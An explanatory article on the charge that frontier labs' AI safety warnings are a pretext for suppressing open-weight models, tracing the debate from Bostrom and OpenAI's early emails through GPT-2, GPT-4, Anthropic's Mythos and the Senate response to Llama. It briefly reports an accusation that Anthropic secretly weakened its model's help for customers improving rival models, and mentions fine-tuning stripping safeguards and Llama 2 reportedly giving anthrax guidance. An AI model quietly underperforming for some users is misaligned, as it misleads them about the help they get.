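# The accusation that AI safety arguments are a pretext for suppressing open-weight models

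## What are open-weight models, and what exactly is the accusation?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app, a website or a paid connection. The companies that make the strongest closed models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that advanced AI could help attackers break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and that people could lose control of it. Since 2023, critics have replied that these warnings are a pretext for getting governments to restrict the free models that compete with paid ones.

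### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes training as a search for the weights that make the gap between predicted and actual outcomes as small as possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Much of the dispute over releasing weights stems from this difference in cost, because it gives those who paid for the training a commercial reason to keep the weights private and gives everyone else a reason to want them published.

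Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of model release. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it through a hosted app, and at the third, other companies' software can send it requests through an application programming interface (API). At the fourth, some API customers can also adapt the model to their own needs. These first four levels all count as closed. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. At the last two, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code together, in one case with restrictions on their use and in the other without.

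Only that far end comes close to open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative sets the standard for open-source software, and its *Openness Made All of This Possible* (July 2026) defines the test as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Llama fails this test because Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and withholds the training code. Someone who has only the weights can change a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), an article by law scholars, goes further and treats each component of an AI system as having its own scale of openness, so the word "open" alone is not very informative.

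In political argument, though, people use "open source" for all of this, and this imprecision does less harm to safety policy than one might expect. Ben Brooks argued on a Lawfare podcast that what matters to a regulator is whether the weights are public. One reason, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), is that licence terms are hard to enforce once the weights are public. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

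In 2023 the argument was largely about Meta, but by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cited an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Competing models that are this capable and free to download are a commercial problem for closed labs. If the labs' warnings are right, these models are also a security problem, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings are motivated by safety or by commercial interest.

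### Why release matters to safety

A closed lab that discovers its model is helping criminals can cancel their accounts, change the model for every customer at once, or withdraw it. None of this works for weights that strangers have already copied. Hosting sites can take a dangerous model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find another copy. Repairs reach only users who choose to install them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as one-directional, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later but can never undo a release.

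The developer also cannot see what people do with the model when it runs on somebody else's machine. A company that runs its own service can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but later training can weaken this safeguard. Bengio and colleagues judge safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Because these risks cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

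Tse and colleagues acknowledge two limits to these points. The largest models take a great deal of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so the danger of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. Their framework also leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. If they are right, that risk gives no special reason to restrict open weights, and the case for restriction has to rest on misuse.

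### The case for release

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without its maker's permission. They can check the company's claims, look for biases and bugs, and test the model with the same tools an attacker would use. Some research needs the weights themselves, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Supporters often borrow a saying from software, that with enough eyes on the code all bugs are shallow. The saying applies less well to models, because weights are billions of unlabelled numbers that people can't read line by line as they can source code. Bengio and colleagues agree that a wider pool of testers is more likely to find a flaw, but add that this isn't guaranteed.

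Open-weight models also have an economic appeal. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that startups and researchers will build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify. A hospital can adapt an open-weight model to write up medical notes while keeping its patients' records on its own computers. Speakers of a minority language that no large company would find worth serving can adapt a model to their language.

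Buyers also worry about depending on a single supplier, and in June 2026 they saw how access could be lost. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that the US government had barred non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic had to suspend access for all customers. No one could have suspended access this way to a model running on a customer's own servers. Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Reflection, puts three providers' share of American enterprises' API use at about 88%.

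Defenders need access to open-weight models too, because a security team can run one on its own network to look for weaknesses or respond to a break-in without waiting for a closed provider to approve the work. Attackers can download the same model, so whether this argument holds depends on which side gains more.

The two camps directly contradict each other on some points. The Open Source Initiative says that the research it cited to the White House found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That is hard to reconcile with what Bengio and colleagues say about safeguards, unless attackers get around the protections of closed models nearly as easily, or gain little from either kind of model. Whether either is true is a question of marginal risk, the danger a released model adds to what existing tools already allow. The camps disagree less about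 weaker models, since Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

### Terms of the policy argument

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It can adapt a general model for legal or medical work, and it can also weaken the model's safeguards. Some closed labs sell fine-tuning as a service that they oversee, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model without oversight.

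In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It does not require the teacher's weights, so a rival can distil a closed model through an ordinary API account. Complaints about distillation are still easily confused with complaints about open weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, objects that Washington used trade and sanctions tools when the conduct at issue, by the government's own account, was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling.

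In this dispute, "licensing" means requiring developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model, not the copyright licence that comes with a download. A licensing authority would have reason to be stricter with open weights, since it can order a company to suspend a service but cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Thresholds are meant to spare small developers, but they don't depend on revenue, so a company that spends heavily on a model and gives it away has the same duties as one that sells access.

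Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It does not have to involve corruption. A large firm can afford audits and lawyers that would put a small one out of business, so it may benefit from a rule it sincerely supports.

### Who makes the accusation

Venture investors make the accusation most plainly. In an op-ed first published in The Wall Street Journal, Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the public argument for AI regulation is safety, but wrote, "we believe the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation". The firm invests in startups that build on open models. More recently, it has defended open models on grounds of national competitiveness, including in an April 2026 paper by Ramaswamy and Perault.

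The open-source researchers Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu make a narrower charge in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026). They describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly whose prices only open models keep in check, but they do not say that the labs' warnings are lies. They apply the word "pretext" to rivalry with China, which they fear politicians will use as an excuse to regulate open source.

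On the political right, Bolt (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, wrote on the conservative site Townhall in September that the large companies' push for federal rules is aimed at open-source AI. Bolt had explained the reasoning two days earlier in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026). The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed slowing the most advanced development, and their firms already have the capital, data centres and legal departments to survive complicated rules. The executives' support for a slowdown is on record, but Bolt infers that they want a monopoly from who would profit. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion the same week, calling the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a trojan horse" in remarks posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026). Vance was speaking of AI rules in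 general, and he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

The best-known academic accusers are still Andrew Ng of Stanford and Yann LeCun of New York University, who made the charge in 2023 while also working in the industry. A more recent article on Truth on the Market makes it more calmly. The article disputes Dean Ball's claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Ball is a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, so his argument shows that someone at a closed lab sees open weights as a threat to investment. But he made this economic argument openly, so it isn't a hidden motive.

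By November 2026, the suspicion had reached the technology press. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their commercial lead.

### Four claims and how to test them

The accusation combines four claims: the warnings are insincere, the evidence of danger is weak, the closed labs sought restrictions on open weights, and the resulting rules harmed open developers. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a company may sincerely fear catastrophe and still lobby for a rule that ruins its small rivals, and a cynical company may issue a warning that turns out to be correct.

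Motive is the hardest part of the accusation to establish, because nobody can observe it directly. The most useful evidence comes from cases where sincere belief and commercial interest would lead a lab to different positions. If a lab worried about open release before it had anything to sell, that is evidence of sincerity. So is a position that stays the same when the lab's commercial interest changes, for instance after it begins releasing open weights of its own, as OpenAI did in August 2025. A position that changes with commercial interest suggests pretext, although public pressure can cause the same change. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026 only after their absence had become news, so their signatures are weak evidence of what either company believed.

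Warnings about open-weight models are also more credible from people who stand to lose if the warnings are heeded. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, releases open-weight models itself and still describes their risks as distinct and irreversible. That is better evidence than the same statement from a closed lab, although a developer may gain something by looking responsible. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants frontier AI development stopped for fear of systems that improve themselves beyond control, but argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that this does not require a ban on open weights. This suggests also checking whether a lab's proposals go beyond what its stated fear calls for. A lab that feared runaway self-improvement but asked only for limits on its competitors' free models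 would need to explain why.

The evidence claim does not depend on who is speaking. Experiments can settle part of it by comparing what people achieve with an open-weight model to what they achieve with a closed model or web search. Real incidents are also evidence if investigators can trace them to an open-weight model and show that the attacker had no easy substitute. The absence of disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse had not occurred, but warned against taking this as proof of safety while capabilities were still rising. It would also be a mistake to treat every year without a disaster as only a delay. People who warn about a particular model should specify what harm they expect and by when, so that others can check.

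Claims about lobbying can be checked against documents such as draft bills, testimony, written submissions and disclosure filings. Ramaswamy, chief legal officer at Andreessen Horowitz, asserted in The Information that large incumbents had used a series of Senate forums to press for licensing that would largely cut out competitors. Transcripts and submissions from such meetings can confirm or refute his claim. The harder cases are proposals that never mention open weights but set conditions an open developer cannot meet, such as a duty to monitor every user. Masnick accuses Anthropic of roughly this. But such conditions may be unintentional. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that proposals often tacitly assume that one company builds a product and controls what happens to it afterwards. A legislator who has only dealt with companies of that sort could write such a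 rule without being lobbied. A lab's response to a proposed amendment sparing open developers can therefore help show whether it meant to exclude them.

Judging a rule's effect on open-weight models requires comparing developers' behavior before and after it came into force. The evidence of suppression would be open developers delaying releases, withholding weights or leaving a market more than closed developers did under the same rule. Compliance costs matter relative to a developer's size, and a rule that covers only the largest training runs may not apply to most open developers. Forecasts of harm made while a bill is under debate do not show its effect, particularly if lawmakers then change the bill. Slater reports that in recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out the mismatches and secured changes that kept the safety aims.

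## Did worries about openness come before the commercial reasons to stay closed?

People who defend the closed labs often answer the charge of pretext by pointing out that philosophers and bloggers were arguing against the open release of advanced AI years before anyone sold access to a chatbot, so nobody can have invented the argument to protect chatbot sales. They are right about the dates, but the dates are stronger evidence about the philosophers' motives than about OpenAI's, because OpenAI was competing with Google from the day it launched, long before it had a product.

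### Early arguments against openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary for worries about openness. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A 2009 draft already used the term, six years before OpenAI existed. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, since knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be all the guidance a capable builder needs. Even drawing attention to published facts can help an attacker choose the best of countless options.

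The same article lists a "competitiveness hazard", the risk that a rival grows stronger by learning something, with the theft of a firm's intellectual property as a special case. So the paper that gave safety researchers their term for dangerous knowledge also covered ordinary trade secrets. Bostrom catalogued harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

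The argument about AI in particular took shape in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because his job is easier. Dr. Good's only hope is a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join his team. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

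This reasoning assumes that AI will go from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence in a very short time (a "hard takeoff"), and that such a system will be difficult to control. Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, the main worry would be who owned the AI, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. But he thought governments could deal with a monopolist, and that rich people getting better software was a far smaller danger than human extinction.

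Others disagreed at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for open-source AI and for public opposition to secret large-scale projects. On takeoff, Hibbard pointed to the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. That is a serious objection to Alexander's story, because Dr. Amoral can't do much with instructions for building an AI if he can't afford the computing power. It applies less to published weights, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community and said many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build human-level AI in a few hands.

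The fullest early analysis was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), a version of which appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. Bostrom's main objection was that openness would make the last stage of a race to build superhuman AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose that making the system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A team with a long lead could do that work and stay ahead, but in a close race the delay would hand the lead to someone less careful. A safety measure that made the system run a hundred times slower would create the same problem.

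Bostrom also credited openness with lowering the chance that a small group will capture the benefits of AI and with letting in outside experts. He thought these experts might be especially useful for safety because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He judged almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term. He also thought openness about safety techniques was good at every stage, provided it did not reveal too much else. He worried about sharing science and code when the most advanced systems were close.

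A closed lab that cites Bostrom's paper today is citing a slightly different argument from its own. Bostrom wrote mainly about source code and scientific ideas, and he stressed the danger of a hurried race among developers. The present argument for restricting open weights rests mostly on misuse by criminals and hostile states. Bostrom's 2011 example of the pathogen sequence is closer to that argument, but it concerns biology.

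In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to publish them. Nate Soares, its director, explained that some of the work might speed up the development of dangerous systems, and that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. MIRI sold nothing, and the policy gave its donors less information for judging its work.

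In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a defence exists that people can adopt quickly. Security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws because a company can send everyone a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their own work. No company can send out a patch that stops people from believing a convincing fake. The question of whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway is an early version of the marginal-risk test.

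None of these writers had a model to sell, so their worry is hard to explain as a business strategy, but they did know people who would later have one. Bostrom's 2016 paper thanks DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google already owned DeepMind by then, and Shevlane and Dafoe both later went to work at DeepMind.

### What OpenAI's founders said in private

OpenAI's founders discussed limits on openness before they announced the organisation. Their messages, many of them from Elon Musk's lawsuit, appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back, and Musk agreed. In November Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

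In an interview that Alexander quoted, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy at the December launch that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone," though he had been planning an exception three weeks earlier.

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders through Hassabis of DeepMind, a competitor. On 2 January 2016 he sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. OpenAI masked the sender's name when it first published the exchange, but a court copy printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis. He had reasons both to oppose and to welcome OpenAI's openness. DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for staff, and many researchers liked the idea of a lab that published everything, but DeepMind could also have used OpenAI's published work for free.

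Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, largely accepted the post's reasoning in a message to which Musk replied "Yup". He wrote that if a hard takeoff came and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. As AI drew nearer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits. In a parenthesis, he added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes".

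These lines became evidence eight years later, when Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported his allegation that OpenAI had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. In a public reply, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at every kind of task. The quotation stopped just before the parenthesis about recruitment, although OpenAI also released the full message, which sdan (2024) transcribed. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* cited the parenthesis and concluded that OpenAI's openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic.

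TheWrap may be right about that, but the email is still better evidence for OpenAI's sincerity about safety than against it, because this is one of the few cases in the dispute where belief can be separated so clearly from self-interest. In January 2016 openness served OpenAI's interests by attracting researchers, and Sutskever gave safety as the reason for closing later. He said so privately, to colleagues, when OpenAI had no sales to protect and no regulator to persuade.

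The email reflects less well on the founders' candour, because they were benefiting from a promise that they already expected to withdraw. By March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, was at least proposing to tell *Wired*, more frankly, that giving research away was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Bostrom recognised the same year that a lab that can stop being open whenever it chooses has not credibly committed itself to sharing anything.

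Other reasons for secrecy soon appeared. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which might be a reason to change course. Brockman agreed. In January 2018 someone whose name OpenAI masked emailed Musk a competitive argument. The sender wrote that a lab too poor to compete with Google only helped Google "for free" by publishing, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk called the email "exactly right" and forwarded it to Sutskever and Brockman.

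In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns, while putting more weight on sharing safety and policy research. That matches Sutskever's email of 2016. The Charter did not cite the risk of helping Google as a reason to publish less, although two of OpenAI's leaders had received that argument ten weeks earlier. It is unknown whether the argument influenced them, but from this point on OpenAI had both a safety reason and a competitive reason to become less open, and had given the public only the safety reason.

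### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's warning in February 2019. Its new language model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on text from eight million web pages, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code, saying that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It described the decision as an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work.

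Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also led machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hype. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University considered GPT-2 a fairly ordinary advance and blamed OpenAI's publicity for the alarm in the press. Another objection was that a well-funded propagandist could rebuild the model, but a graduate student who wanted to study its flaws could not.

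OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and watched what happened. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-sized copy, which they said anyone could have made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could fine-tune the model to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other checks.

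Critics took the quiet outcome as proof that the fear had been exaggerated. Supporters of the staged release could reply that the delay had given people time to prepare, though the Brown copy had already been public for more than two months. The episode favours OpenAI on the narrower question of motive. OpenAI had no product in February 2019, so withholding GPT-2 protected no sales, although it did bring publicity. OpenAI's own timeline dates the creation of its profit-making arm to March 2019, a month after the decision, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By November OpenAI had investors to please, yet it released the weights, which a company using the warning as cover for a business plan would have had good reason to keep.

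### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The change came in June 2020, when OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. The first reason it gave was commercial, that the income would help pay for research. It also said that smaller organisations would struggle to run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. Its obligations to Microsoft then grew. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers, which says that Microsoft's 2019 licence covered a single model, but that in 2021 Microsoft secured the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, short of AGI. Releasing the weights would have made that right much less valuable.

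OpenAI's leaders still considered an open release, and their private reasons for it were competitive. In an October 2022 email, which Willison (2026) quoted from the trial exhibits, Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers, before Stability AI, known for its open image generator, or someone else did so. He wrote that the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Sutskever worried in a text message that year that OpenAI was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to reach developers, which she thought would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition, but she objected to rushing out a release just because Stability was about to publish something similar.

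These messages show executives at a closed lab planning to deprive smaller rivals of investment, which is roughly what the accusers suspect. But the executives planned to do this by releasing an open model, while the accusation usually assumes that closure suppresses competition. The messages also suggest that by late 2022 OpenAI's leaders did not think a model as capable as GPT-3 was too dangerous to release. That is compatible with the 2016 plan, which reserved secrecy for more advanced systems. But Altman said he wanted to release the model soon because of Stability, and he did not cite any new finding about safety. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025.

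By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was withholding far more than weights. The GPT-4 Technical Report gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training methods, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at that point, and that safety would become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

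A lab's chief scientist rarely says publicly that a secrecy decision was mainly commercial. The commercial explanation also fits what was withheld. GPT-4's design is of little use to a fraudster, who cannot afford to train the model, and the people best placed to use it worked at other large companies. But in Bostrom's analysis those companies were also the danger, because each one that kept pace would make it harder for the leader to slow down for safety. A lab that believes this will hide its methods from the same people as a lab that cares only about profit, so we cannot tell the two motives apart here by looking at who is kept out. The better test is whether the leader ever uses its lead to slow down.

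Musk's lawsuit ended without a finding on why OpenAI became closed. At the 2026 trial, his lawyer Steven Molo argued that the company had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours, but Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that it did not rule on their merits. The trial is useful to this dispute mainly for its documents.

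### What it proves to have worried first

The early record rules out the crudest version of the accusation, that closed labs invented the danger of openness once free models began to threaten their sales. By 2016, Alexander and Bostrom had described the danger, and Sutskever had privately accepted much of the argument. MIRI had changed its practice by 2018, even though doing so put it at some disadvantage.

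People who repeated the argument in 2023 did not necessarily share Bostrom's reasons. An old and respectable argument is more useful to a self-interested company than a new one, because the company can cite independent authors for it. Bostrom anticipated something like this in a footnote to his discussion of whether an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better to keep outsiders away. He wrote that most groups will see themselves that way whether or not they are, so the argument could "easily support rationalizations". This can happen without anyone lying. A founder who worried about open release in 2016 may find the worry more persuasive in 2023, when acting on it is also profitable.

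A stronger test is whether OpenAI became more closed as its models became more dangerous, as the 2016 email and the Charter predicted. To some extent it did, releasing GPT-2, keeping GPT-3's weights private and withholding even the description of GPT-4. But its income and its obligations to investors grew over the same years, so either safety or commercial motives could explain the trend. The exceptions are more informative, and most followed moves by competitors. Altman's 2022 proposal was a response to Stability. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, he wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, although Sutskever had said less than two years earlier that the mistake was sharing too much.

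Safety is by far the most likely explanation for the academics and MIRI. It is also a good explanation for OpenAI up to 2019, though OpenAI was competing with Google from the start. From 2020, OpenAI's own statements cited commercial reasons alongside safety, and in 2023 Sutskever put the commercial reasons first.

### Mythos and the newer complaint about secrecy

Several people involved in the GPT-2 decision, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable model. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general sale because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools.

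Open-source advocates have reason to dislike this arrangement even though it involved no open weights. The chosen partners, many of them large technology companies, got a strong tool early, while everyone else had to take Anthropic's account of the danger largely on trust. Two students were able to rebuild GPT-2 within six months and let others judge whether the alarm had been justified, but nobody could do that with a model as expensive as Mythos.

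The restriction counts in Anthropic's favour on motive because it meant turning away paying customers. But it also brought publicity, as GPT-2's had, and selling to a small group is less of a sacrifice for a company that is short of computing power. The suspension of Mythos 5 in June is a separate case because the government forced it on Anthropic.

The same month, Nathan Lambert and Xu described a practice that is harder to defend. They accused Anthropic of "monopolistic muscle" for reducing its most advanced model's capability when customers used it to improve somebody else's model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service already restricted the use of their models to build competing ones, an ordinary commercial condition. Weakening the model goes further, because a customer may get worse help without having broken any rule against fraud or cyberattacks.

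A developer might reasonably limit how much its model helps with AI research for safety reasons if AI that speeds up that research is dangerous, as people who fear a hard takeoff believe. That concern applies no matter who does the research, so a limit that also covered Anthropic's own work on new models would be consistent with it. A limit that applied only to outsiders would slow Anthropic's competitors while leaving Anthropic free to do the research it considered dangerous.

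## What did safety groups, activists and senators demand after Meta released Llama?

In 2023 Meta began giving away language models similar to those that OpenAI and Google sold or kept private. Two senators asked Meta to explain its decision, while about 25 protesters demanded that it stop. Several nonprofits went further and drafted rules that would have covered models people had already downloaded. Critics of the safety movement often cite these rules, and they describe much of the content correctly. But the nonprofits didn't sell chatbots, so the rules are better evidence that some people wanted to restrict open weights than that closed labs were behind the effort.

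### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters. Within days someone put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could remove them. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta said it would keep its open research practices anyway. But the company was divided. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy teams resisted when researchers in Paris wanted to release an AI system they called Genesis, and that executives argued early that year about how cautious to be.

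On 6 June the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). They asked what risk assessments Meta had made, how it had chosen the approved researchers, why it had not offered access through an API instead, and whether it had a policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. They did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA or to stop releasing models.

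The senators accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that outside researchers could find flaws in a published model more easily than in GPT-4, and that centralising AI expertise might entrench the large technology companies. But they objected that Meta could no longer correct LLaMA when people abused it.

Their evidence of harm was thin. In their main example, ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, and LLaMA wrote it. That shows a difference in safeguards, but a fraudster can write such a note without help. They also mentioned automated conversations on Tinder, and they conceded that criminals had already misused ChatGPT for malware and fraud.

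Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The article noted that Sam Altman had appeared before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new AI agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter "a threat made to open source". He said that officials disliked open source because it was hard to control, and that some proprietary companies would rather see it disappear.

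Nothing in the letter shows that OpenAI prompted it, though the timing makes Thierer's suspicion understandable. Senators writing on behalf of the leading companies would also have had little reason to warn about those companies' dominance. Blumenthal and Hawley did move towards the companies' position later, in September, when they published a framework that would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence.

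### Llama 2 and the Senate forum

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, and this time permitted commercial use. The release included a base version with no safety training. Robison (2023) pointed out in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that the terms were designed to shut out large competitors. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's special permission.

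Zuckerberg defended the policy at a closed Senate forum on 13 September. In his prepared remarks (*Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023), he argued that open release let more people find and fix problems, gave smaller businesses access to good tools, and kept the technical standard American. He mentioned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also said that Meta was "not zealots" about openness and would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence. He therefore accepted that a model could be too dangerous to release, but disagreed with his critics about when that would happen.

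Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticising social media companies, told the senators that Llama 2, after some prompting by his engineers, gave them a detailed walkthrough of how to make anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone looking for a guide could find one on YouTube. Harris said such guides did not come up on YouTube, and that Llama 2's answer was more detailed anyway.

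Accounts of the exchange differ. One senator remembered it as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, though the meeting soon moved on to the next speaker. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* repeated a later, second-hand story that Zuckerberg's answer left the room laughing. The senators' accounts are better evidence because they were present.

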